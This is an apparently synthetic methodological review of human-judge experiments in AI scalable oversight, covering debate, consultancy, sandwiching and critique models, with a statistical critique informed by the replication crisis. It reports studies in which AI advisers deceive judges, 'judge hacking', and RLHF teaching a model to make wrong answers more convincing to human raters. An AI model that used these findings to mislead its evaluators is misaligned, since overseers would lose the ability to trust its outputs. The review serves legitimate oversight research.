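# Lessons from the replication crisis for experiments with human judges of AI: preregistration, statistical power and effect sizes

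## Background: experiments with human judges and the replication crisis in psychology

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems that know or can do more than the people supervising them. Researchers test oversight methods in experiments where a human participant, the judge, decides which of two answers to a question is right, usually with help from an AI system or a person playing the part of one. The researchers already know the right answer and check the judge's decision against it. Each decision by one judge on one question is called a judgement, and most judges make several. These experiments use the methods of psychology, which went through a replication crisis in the 2010s. When researchers repeated published psychology studies with new participants, about half of the findings or fewer replicated, and the effects were much smaller on average.

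### Why oversight depends on human judgement

Developers shape the behaviour of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, partly through people's ratings. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human annotators evaluate specific outputs of a model, and developers train a scoring function on those evaluations and use it to align the model (Halpern, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The scoring function stands in for the annotators, so it reproduces their mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

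The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Developers have other AI models do some of the rating. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes both human and machine labels as flawed, because human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation. A developer who relies on machine labels also needs some way of knowing that they are right, which at some point requires a human check.

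Human judges lean on prior beliefs and intuitions, which an AI system that gains from a favourable verdict may learn to exploit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this failure "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their experiments used both people and language models as judges, and the two groups responded differently to the same kind of debate. Tests on model judges are cheap, but they cannot establish how people will perform.

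### One experiment from the judge's seat

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge sees a reading-comprehension question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one of them correct, but cannot read the story. In an invented example, the question is why a pilot refuses to land, and the answers are that he fears an infection and that he is hiding a passenger. The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer. Judges have no evidence at this point, and in 91% of the debates the opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

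Two debaters can read the whole story, which averages about 27,700 characters. The researchers randomly assign each debater one of the answers to defend. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. A speech can be up to 750 characters long, and up to 250 of those can be quotations from the story. The software highlights verbatim quotations, so the judge knows they are genuine, but anything else a debater writes may be false. In one round, the two debaters together can quote at most about 1.8% of an average story.

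The judge then writes back, perhaps with a question or an objection, revises the probabilities, and either ends the debate or takes a small penalty for another round. The software withholds each speech until both debaters have submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would reveal which debater is dishonest.

When the judge stops, the final probabilities become the verdict, and the researchers score it by the formula

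S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, while the same confidence in the wrong answer costs far more, with a score of about −3.4. Under this rule judges do best on average by stating what they really believe. The researchers ranked judges by average score on a leaderboard and paid them by the hour whatever they scored. The main outcome was simpler: accuracy, the share of judgements that favour the correct answer.

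The known answers came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues picked questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. These questions are hard but have an agreed answer. However, the researchers estimated from the debaters' own ratings of the questions that even an ideal judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

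### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

The procedure above is a debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who makes a false claim gives the opponent a chance to refute it, and a system trained to win debates learns to avoid false claims.

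Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to test whether the opponent in a debate makes a difference. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge questions the consultant for as many rounds as seem useful. The consultant gets twice a debater's character allowance, so the judge can receive as much text per round as in a debate. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert who may be arguing for a falsehood. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of AI, although a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In a variant, open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

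Experiments with either procedure need a checked answer to score the judges, but scalable oversight is for cases in which nobody can check the answer. To get around this, Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an approach she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then try to help the less capable group reach the judgements that the more capable group would have reached. Her leading example was health advice, where a language model may have absorbed more medical knowledge than a layperson has and still give poor answers.

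Bowman, Hyun and colleagues set out the rules for sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In the medical case, a group of non-clinicians tries to get reliable advice from the model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians assess the group's performance only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that someone can catch their mistakes. If a technique keeps passing such tests across many tasks, researchers gain some reason to trust it where no expert exists, though this is an extrapolation. Cotra argued that a technique that works for people at several levels of skill has no obvious reason to fail once the model moves slightly past the best of them. This is a reasonable guess, but sandwiching cannot test it.

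Few experiments follow the full design. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an existing answer key, and they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. A reader commenting on Cotra's post suggested an even simpler shortcut, which is to take people who could solve the task and give them too little time or withhold a relevant fact. Experiments that hide the story from judges take this approach. These judges are non-experts only because they have not read the text, so the experiment tests a gap in information and provides less evidence about gaps in skill or reasoning.

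The first sandwiching experiment was also small. Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each of two question sets and collected answers to 100 questions per set. With the model's help, participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided accuracy by up to 36 points. These results leave out one participant in each group who had done far better unaided than the other four. The researchers explained that the design requires non-experts who lack certain knowledge or skill, which such strong participants would have. This reason is sensible, but each exclusion removed a fifth of the group.

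### The call for social scientists

The argument that people are the uncertain part of oversight predates all these experiments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) started from the plan of asking people many questions to teach AI systems what people want. If people answered reliably, only the machine learning would remain in doubt, and more data would improve the result. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can think about a problem for only so long. Whether an oversight method works is therefore partly an empirical question about human reasoning, and Irving and Askell thought that answering it took more than a background in machine learning. When they announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI, their employer at the time, was hiring full-time social science researchers for this work.

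Irving and Askell expected debate to improve the answers of good judges and worsen those of poor ones. A good judge can follow an argument that he or she could not have devised, but a judge who accepts anything that flatters a prejudice will be misled, because debaters who want to win will supply it. They guessed that there might be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it harms, but they did not know on which side of it people fall.

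Because AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, they proposed that people play all the parts. That obstacle has since gone, and in the experiments by Carro and colleagues a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied the debaters. The conditions that Irving and Askell set for a good test still apply:

- The researchers know the true answer, and the false one is plausible.
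- The debaters know more than the judge, who can still check some facts.
- A complete proof is too long for one side to write out within the debate.
- Nothing in a debater's manner, such as tone of voice or a long pause, betrays the lie.
- There are enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance.

They warned that the last condition would be hard to meet, because researchers would want to test many variants of debate and many ways of training judges. The conditions also conflict, since realistic questions require expert debaters, who are scarce and may have little practice at lying.

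Irving and Askell's own informal trials showed how easily a test can mislead. In one game, two debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. The honest debater usually won. The researchers did not trust the result, because a judge could expose a human liar by asking both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and an AI system might lie fluently at that speed. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had sat through the debate misunderstood the question and sided with the liar.

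They most feared that an experiment would seem to validate a method that does not work. For the same reason, they valued negative results, which would leave time to look for another method. They also thought a comparison between two forms of debate might hold better for future systems than an absolute figure for either one.

### Effect size, p-value, confidence interval and power

Researchers usually use a statistical test to decide whether an experiment supports a method. Suppose 100 judges each answer one question without help and 70 are right, while another 100 each answer one after reading a debate and 80 are right. The calculations that follow were made for this report. They assume that the judgements are independent and use the standard normal approximation for comparing two proportions.

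The effect size is how large the difference is, here 10 percentage points of accuracy. Psychologists often express effects as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one follows perfectly from the other. The 10-point difference corresponds to an r of about 0.12.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if debate had no effect. Here it is about 0.10, so about one in ten such experiments on a useless method would show a gap of 10 points or more purely because of which judges happened to land in which group. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the method is useless.

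A confidence interval gives a range of true differences that fit the data. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, so 200 judgements are too few to show whether debate might do slight harm or a great deal of good.

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If debate raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, a study with 100 judges in each group has power of about 37%, so nearly two in three such studies would miss a useful effect. With 400 judges in each group, power rises to about 91%.

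Low power also inflates the effects found in studies with significant results. With 100 judges per group, the observed difference has to reach about 12 points to be significant, so a study that finds a significant difference will overstate a true difference of 10. If journals print mainly significant results, most of the estimates readers see will be too large.

### The replication crisis

Psychologists had worried for decades that published findings might not replicate before anyone measured the problem on a large scale. In November 2011, the Open Science Collaboration began a series of direct replications, which repeat a study with the same procedure and new participants. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the 100 replications that its 270 contributors completed, on studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology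 journals. The contributors used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original researchers to review the plans, registered each protocol publicly before running it and reported every result.

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive finding. Only 35 of those 97 findings, or 36%, were significant in the same direction in the replications. The replications had an average power of 92%, so about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and as large as published. Chance alone cannot explain the shortfall. The mean effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. Findings in social psychology replicated least often, at 14 of 55. Studies with higher original p-values failed more often, whereas the experience and expertise of the teams made little difference.

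The Open Science Collaboration stressed that no single measure determines whether a study has replicated. The replicating teams judged 39% of the replications successful, and 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replications' confidence intervals. The British Psychological Society quoted Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, as calling the outcome a demonstration of self-correction in science.

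Further projects followed, and a much larger one appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the well-powered replications in earlier work succeeded, with effects about half the original size on average. The new study tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields ranging from economics to education. It found that 55.1% of the claims replicated. The rate was 49.3% when counted by paper, which keeps papers with many claims from dominating, and 49.0% for the 58 psychology papers.

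Effects shrank more than the success rates alone would suggest. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, and in psychology from 0.29 to 0.11. In a judge experiment with two equal groups and an average accuracy of 75%, a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a difference of about 22 percentage points between the groups' accuracy, and a correlation of 0.10 to about 9 points (calculated for this reference). A team that planned its study around the larger difference would recruit far too few judges to detect the smaller one.

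Tyner and colleagues give several reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of defining success. Effect sizes were bound to shrink somewhat because the project selected only positive findings, which favours studies whose results were inflated by chance. A replication can fail even if the original finding was correct, because the new participants or setting may differ in some way that matters. It can also succeed when the original interpretation is wrong, because both studies may share a faulty measure.

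The usual explanations for the replication crisis are complementary. Small samples give noisy estimates, and selecting results for publication at p < 0.05 favors estimates that noise has enlarged. Selective reporting leaves out disappointing results; in a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the claims were significant. Flexible analysis, in which researchers choose exclusions, outcomes, tests or stopping points after seeing the data, can turn an unclear result into a significant one. Academic careers reward novel findings more than corrections of old ones, which makes all these problems worse. These causes are not specific to psychology, and replications in preclinical cancer biology have had similar results.

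## What the main debate experiments measured and found

The three best-known experiments comparing debate and consultancy with human judges were published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In each, judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The evidence is stronger for some of these results than for others, and the experiments addressed slightly different questions because the researchers chose different judges, advisers and topics.

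### Judges, questions and advisers

Michael and colleagues worked with 19 New York University employees. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They took turns as debaters, consultants and judges, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story. Between February and August 2023 they completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies. People also judged another 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters and consultants.

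Some questions came up more than once. Based on the average number of judgements per question, the human debates covered about 107 different questions and the human consultancies about 61 (calculated for this reference).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same dataset of science-fiction stories but had language models play every adviser. In their main test the adviser was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the same model, prompted to act as a judge, picked the most persuasive one. Every session had three rounds, in which a consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so the judge had the same amount to read either way.

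The researchers recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform. After a trial phase, they kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and wrote the best explanations. They deliberately did not select for accuracy, because in real oversight nobody would have an answer key. But when most judges are right, those who agree with the majority tend to be right too, so the 21 were probably better judges than typical crowd workers.

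The main test used 47 questions, each about a different story, and every judge answered all of them. The judges made 953 judgements, about 20 per question, split almost evenly between static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. In the static versions, the judge read a finished transcript. In the interactive versions, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Consultancy needs someone to question the consultant, so in the static version GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person made the final decision. Every question appeared in all four protocols, so no protocol could do better just because it had easier questions, which was possible in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

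Both of these experiments used stories so that judges would start with no opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose claims about COVID-19, on which judges would already have opinions. They screened 650 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, and selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles.

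GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, argued in both protocols and cited reference sources. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before the session and again after three rounds. After removing low-quality sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Participants completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 judged any debates (calculated for this reference), so the two protocols did not have quite the same judges.

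### Accuracy after debate and consultancy

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Judges' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies.

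Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, which is worse than the −1 a judge gets for guessing immediately. Some of this loss comes from the penalty for each extra round, and some from judges who were confident and wrong.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and neither figure differed significantly from the results with human advisers. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated the same quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so having an opponent to expose its lies helped little. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled the judge in 40% of cases.

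A year later, Khan and colleagues did find that debate had an advantage when the advisers were AIs. Judges were 88% accurate in debates and 78% accurate in consultancies. The difference was clear in the static protocols (p = 0.001) and borderline in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). These p-values correspond to gaps of roughly 11 to 12 points in the static protocols and 6 to 7 points in the interactive ones (calculated for this reference, assuming an ordinary comparison of two proportions, about 238 independent judgements per protocol and 88% accuracy in debate). The advantage seems to have been smaller when the judge could question the adviser, which is the more realistic case.

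Judges were equally accurate whether or not they took part in the debate. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debaters towards points the judges were unsure about. Michael and colleagues had included judge participation in their protocol after pilot debates without it left both judges and debaters confused.

Khan and colleagues also report that judges who saw no transcript were right 60% of the time. They collected this figure afterwards, on a separate set of 24 questions, so part of the 28-point gap between it and the 88% for debate could reflect how hard each set was. In another follow-up, weaker models debated 32 new questions, and judges did worse than with GPT-4-Turbo. That result fits the idea that better debaters help judges, but it does not isolate the debaters' skill, because the questions changed too.

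Both teams reviewed the wrong judgements to see what had happened. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the evidence that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues found this in 52% of the consultancy errors and Khan and colleagues in 74%. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side overlooked or misused good evidence, which happened in 46% and 67% of the errors respectively.

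Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that accuracy in debate would rise with more skilled debaters, though they noted that dishonest debaters would improve too. Their percentages are based on only about 24 debates and 25 consultancies that judges got wrong. The researchers labelled the errors themselves, knowing which protocol each transcript came from.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) described both experiments as positive evidence for debate in some settings, with the caveat that his own result came from a single domain. He also pointed out a flaw in Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate. Their model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. He added that Google DeepMind's tests with model judges on other kinds of task had not favoured debate.

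### How firm the 2023 result is

The p-value of 0.04 reported by Michael and colleagues is close to the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Their error percentages match 24 wrong judgments in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies. A standard two-sided test on these counts, with no continuity correction, gives p = 0.043. If judges had been wrong in one more debate, the p-value would have been 0.059, above the threshold (both p-values calculated for this reference).

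The test also assumes that the judgements are independent, but Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they were not. Several questions came from the same story, some questions had more than one debate, and some people judged far more often than others. As a check, the researchers fitted a model that allows judges to differ in skill, both overall and in each setting. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained statistically significant, with p = 0.0487. The model's estimates imply that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% of the time in consultancy (calculated for this reference).

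The model has no terms for stories or questions. To see whether these mattered, the researchers compared how much outcomes varied within a story and across the whole dataset. If some stories were much easier than others, outcomes would vary less within a story. In human debates they varied slightly more within a story (0.15) than across the dataset (0.13). This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could easily miss a real effect because there were, on average, fewer than three human debates per story and fewer than 1.5 per question.

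The timing of the experiment is harder to correct for. Participants began debating in February 2023, but the researchers devised consultancy only in June. The mix of judges and advisers also changed as the researchers hired different people over the spring and summer. By the time the team began regular feedback sessions, the participants had considerable experience with debates but were still learning to handle consultancies. Some of the 10-point gap may therefore be due to their greater practice with debates. Timing could also have biased the result in the opposite direction, since people who judged consultancies late in the project had more experience of judging in general. The model of judge skill doesn't account for dates, so it can't show which effect was larger.

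Two judges also had a large influence on the result. They were the most accurate, and they decided 36 human debates between them without a mistake. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors said that both judges were also authors. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or about 80% (calculated for this reference). It would be wrong to drop two judges because they did well, and a fair comparison would also remove their consultancies. But nearly a quarter of the debates had a judge who had helped to design the experiment.

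In the same discussion, a critic dismissed the main result as weak because the researchers had tested four settings and reported a significant difference in accuracy for only one pair, with a p-value of 0.04. The critic had expected a larger effect, but was glad that somebody had run the study. The critic also suspected that academic incentives would have led the team to call debate promising whatever they found.

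An author replied that the team honestly regarded the result as positive. They had meant to judge the experiment by comparing human debate with human consultancy, their primary endpoint, because they expected the two protocols to diverge as advisers became more skilled. They did not correct for multiple tests. Another commenter answered the charge of spin by noting that some of the same researchers had already published two papers, both led by Alicia Parrish, in which short debates did not help judges.

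Whether this result needs a correction for multiple testing depends on when the researchers chose the comparison. Four settings allow six pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for all six would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008 (calculated for this reference), which this result does not meet. If the team chose a single comparison in advance, no correction is necessary. The expectation the author described is a plausible reason for choosing this comparison, but readers have only the author's word for it. The team also cannot have chosen it before data collection began, because the experiment did not yet include consultancy when the first debates took place. A dated note written in June, before the first consultancy, would have taken little effort and answered most of the criticism.

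More data would have helped too, but collecting it took a lot of time. The author estimated that each human debate took about two person-hours, or roughly 300 hours for the 154 debates, and the project took nearly a year from the first pilots. The author also argued that the experiment understated the benefits of debate, because the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read. That may be true, but the data cannot show it. The critic was right that the experiment provides weak evidence, but it is still evidence for a benefit and not a negative result.

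### Five weeks of changes before the main test

Khan and colleagues had far more data, largely because language models wrote the arguments. Their annotators spent over a thousand hours making 6,476 judgements. Only 953 of these belong to the main test. Another 2,362 come from seven smaller experiments that the team ran beforehand, over five weeks, and most of the rest come from later follow-ups and, presumably, judge training.

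During those five weeks the researchers changed the debating model, the prompts, the method of selecting speeches and the length limits. Consultants and debaters had not previously had matching word allowances, so debate might have won only because two debaters gave the judge more to read. In the sixth experiment the researchers fixed this serious flaw by giving consultants twice a debater's allowance, and debate still won.

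A long period of adjustment can turn into flexible analysis if researchers keep trying new versions until one works and report only that one. Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by listing every experiment with its date, size and purpose, and by using new questions for the main test. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, and accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. The results were similar when they combined the seven earlier experiments with the main test, for a total of 3,315 judgements.

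This consistency is better evidence than the borderline p-value for the interactive protocols. It is not independent replication, because one team ran all the experiments with the same pool of judges, who grew more experienced along the way. The team stopped giving judges feedback after their initial training to limit this learning.

The stated purpose of the main test was to "get statistically significant results across all protocols using our most optimised models". It is normal to collect a larger sample to get a clear answer. But a team that hopes for significance will find it hard to be neutral about when to stop collecting data or which judgements to leave out, which is a reason to fix the sample size and the analysis beforehand.

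Khan and colleagues collected several judgements of each question under each protocol and measured how much pooling them improved accuracy. When they weighted each judge's vote by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting would not have helped with questions that misled everyone, so many of the errors must have been slips by individual judges or problems with particular transcripts. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from having different judges and how much from having different debates.

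### Judges who already have an opinion

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges answered before hearing any argument and again afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. The difference in final accuracy between the two protocols had a p-value below 0.01.

The 10-point advantage therefore includes a difference of almost 2 points that existed before the judges saw any arguments. Comparing changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy gives debate an advantage of about 8 points (calculated for this reference). The correction matters most for the sceptical judges. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, but their starting accuracy was also 2.7 points higher, which leaves an advantage of about 2 points. For judges with mainstream views, the advantage falls only slightly, from 15.2 points to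 about 14.

Consultancy did harm when the consultant defended the wrong answer, lowering judges' accuracy from 61% to 37%. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer (both results were calculated for this reference from the numbers of sessions). GPT-4o appears to have been much more persuasive when defending wrong answers about COVID-19 than GPT-4 was about science fiction two years earlier, although the topics and judges differ too much for a direct comparison.

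The evidence that debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptical ones, a finding Rahman and colleagues emphasise, is weaker than it appears. The advantage of debate was significant among mainstream judges and not among sceptical ones (p = 0.2), but an effect can be significant in one group and not in another by chance alone. The proper check is to test the difference between the two effects directly. The researchers did this with a model that allows for differences between judges, and the result was not significant (p = 0.13). The data are compatible with a much larger benefit for mainstream judges and also with no difference.

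A chart caption in the paper gives the sceptical judges' 4.7-point advantage a p-value below 0.01, but the main text gives 0.2. A simple test on the numbers of sessions, calculated for this reference and assuming independent judgements, gives about 0.3, so the caption must be wrong. The researchers also adjusted for political stance in their consultancy models but for type of residence in their debate models. They chose type of residence partly with an automatic procedure that adds or removes factors according to how well they fit the data. Their main comparison does not depend on these models, but their claims about belief groups partly do.

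The size of the main result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* changed between versions. In the workshop abstract, debate beat consultancy by 10% overall on COVID-19 claims. In the abstract of the later conference version, the advantage was 4–10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

Between the two versions, the team added human judgements of climate claims, which they had previously tested only with model judges. The COVID-19 figures for each belief group stayed the same, so the lower end of the range most likely comes from the climate claims. If so, the advantage shrank by more than half the first time the researchers tried a new topic. The drop could be due to chance or to a real difference between the topics, but in either case a team planning a similar experiment should not count on a 10-point difference.

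### The experiments side by side

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues belongs in this comparison, although it involved no debate and the model had no assigned answer to defend. Its result suggests that people using an unreliable model can sometimes do better than the model alone, but it is weak evidence of how well they would do with a model that is trying to mislead them.

None of the three debate teams mentions a preregistration in the main text of its paper. The teams also overlap, since Samuel Bowman is an author of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 papers and Julian Michael of the 2023 and 2025 papers. Shared authors make it easier to build on earlier methods, but no fully separate group produced any of these results. The AI advisers were much less capable than the debaters in the later experiments by Carro and colleagues.

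The table gives the figures for debate before those for consultancy. The question counts for Michael and colleagues are estimates calculated for this reference.

| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Judgements | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | One model, chatting freely | 5 per question set, 1 of them excluded | Not a comparison of debate and consultancy | 100 per set | About 10 points above the model alone |
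| Michael and colleagues | People | 19, including 6 researchers | 154 and 96 | About 107 and 61 | 84% and 74%, p = 0.04 (0.0487 allowing for judges) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Same pool | 87 and 76 | About 75 and 76 | 78% and 80%, no significant difference |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21, selected from 30 | 953 over four protocols | 47 | 88% and 78%, p = 0.001 (static) and 0.048 (interactive) |
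| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 68, half of them sceptical | 448 and 448 | 121 | 70.1% and 60.0%, p < 0.01 |

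## How reliable human-feedback and rating studies are

Debate experiments are a small part of the research that depends on human judgement. In many other studies, people rate a model's output, compare two outputs or look for mistakes. Developers collect the same kinds of judgement for RLHF. Researchers call the scoring function in RLHF the reward model because training rewards the outputs it scores highly.

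Rating studies often have no answer key, so researchers measure something easier than accuracy, such as which output people prefer or how many flaws they report. These measures may not be correlated.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Contractors read a question about a passage and a summary that answered the question, then wrote as many criticisms as they could. In half the conditions they also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt with a click. The summaries came from the model, from a person writing honestly, or from the same person deliberately hiding a flaw. For each question, the researchers assigned a different contractor to each of the six combinations of summary type and assistance, so nobody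 worked on the same passage twice.

Contractors reported about 50% more flaws with the model's help. That increase alone is weak evidence that the help made them better at finding flaws, because people who are offered eight ready-made criticisms will probably submit more of them, good or bad. The deliberately hidden flaws provide a better test. Contractors found these 45% of the time with help and 27% without, as judged by the person who had planted each flaw.

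Saunders and colleagues give each figure a margin of 5 points, which is one standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). A 95% interval is about twice as wide. The 18-point benefit has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points (calculated for this reference, treating the two conditions as independent), so the evidence favours a benefit but leaves its size very uncertain. The paper also reports that contractors with help found more valid criticisms that were new, at 0.24 per summary compared with 0.18. By the same calculation, that difference has a p-value of about 0.44, so it could easily be chance.

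The researchers calculated some margins of error by resampling passages and others with the standard formula. Neither method accounts for one person giving many ratings, so the margins don't reflect the possibility that a few unusually careful contractors happened to do more of the work in one condition.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code instead of summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes code reviews. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors then compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

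On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons. In 60.4%, they preferred reviews by people who had started from CriticGPT's draft to reviews by unaided people. CriticGPT reported the most nonexistent bugs, followed by people who started from its drafts, then unaided people.

The intervals given for these percentages look narrow (60.5 to 65.1 for the first) because they are 69% intervals. The usual 95% intervals are about 58 to 67 and about 56 to 65 (calculated for this reference, assuming normally distributed errors). Both stay above 50%, so the preference is probably real. McAleese and colleagues do not state how many raters or programs they used. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times to see how much the result varies, but do not say whether they resampled raters, programs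 or single comparisons. If a few raters made many of the comparisons and the bootstrap resampled single comparisons, even the 95% intervals are too narrow.

Both teams also tried to measure whether critiques help people choose the right answer, and both reported this work in an appendix. Saunders and colleagues first asked contractors which of two answers was better, treating the combined verdict of five unaided people as the truth. Critiques written by people helped significantly, but those written by the model brought small improvements "within noise", and the team dropped the task because it would have needed much more data. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed all its tests, without running the code. They describe the results as broadly negative.

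Critiques may still be useful despite these results, because the programming problems were much harder than the code in the main study and the critic was an early version. But the two studies offer little direct evidence that people who find more flaws also make better decisions, which a reader who saw only the main results might assume. Saunders and colleagues were open about changing their main task after the first one gave an unclear answer, but the change still carries a risk of flexible analysis.

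### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly measured how accurately people judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known solutions. One task used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset from the debate experiments, but here the judges could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the other, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

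For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on judgements collected by Khan and colleagues and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

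The model barely improved at either task, but people approved its answers more often. The false positive rate, here the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, rose in all three settings:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by Khan and colleagues' judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

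In the first setting, judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for correct answers, the false positive rate rose much less. This supports their explanation that the model had adapted to weaknesses in the original reward.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible judges could have produced the result. They calculated each judge's error rate before and after RLHF and tested the average change, so each judge counted equally regardless of how many answers they rated. The p-values were 0.003 for both reading settings and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten judges. Nine of those ten made more errors after RLHF. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 0.02 (a sign test calculated for this reference), so the programming result is somewhat firmer than it appears from the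 p-value of 0.049.

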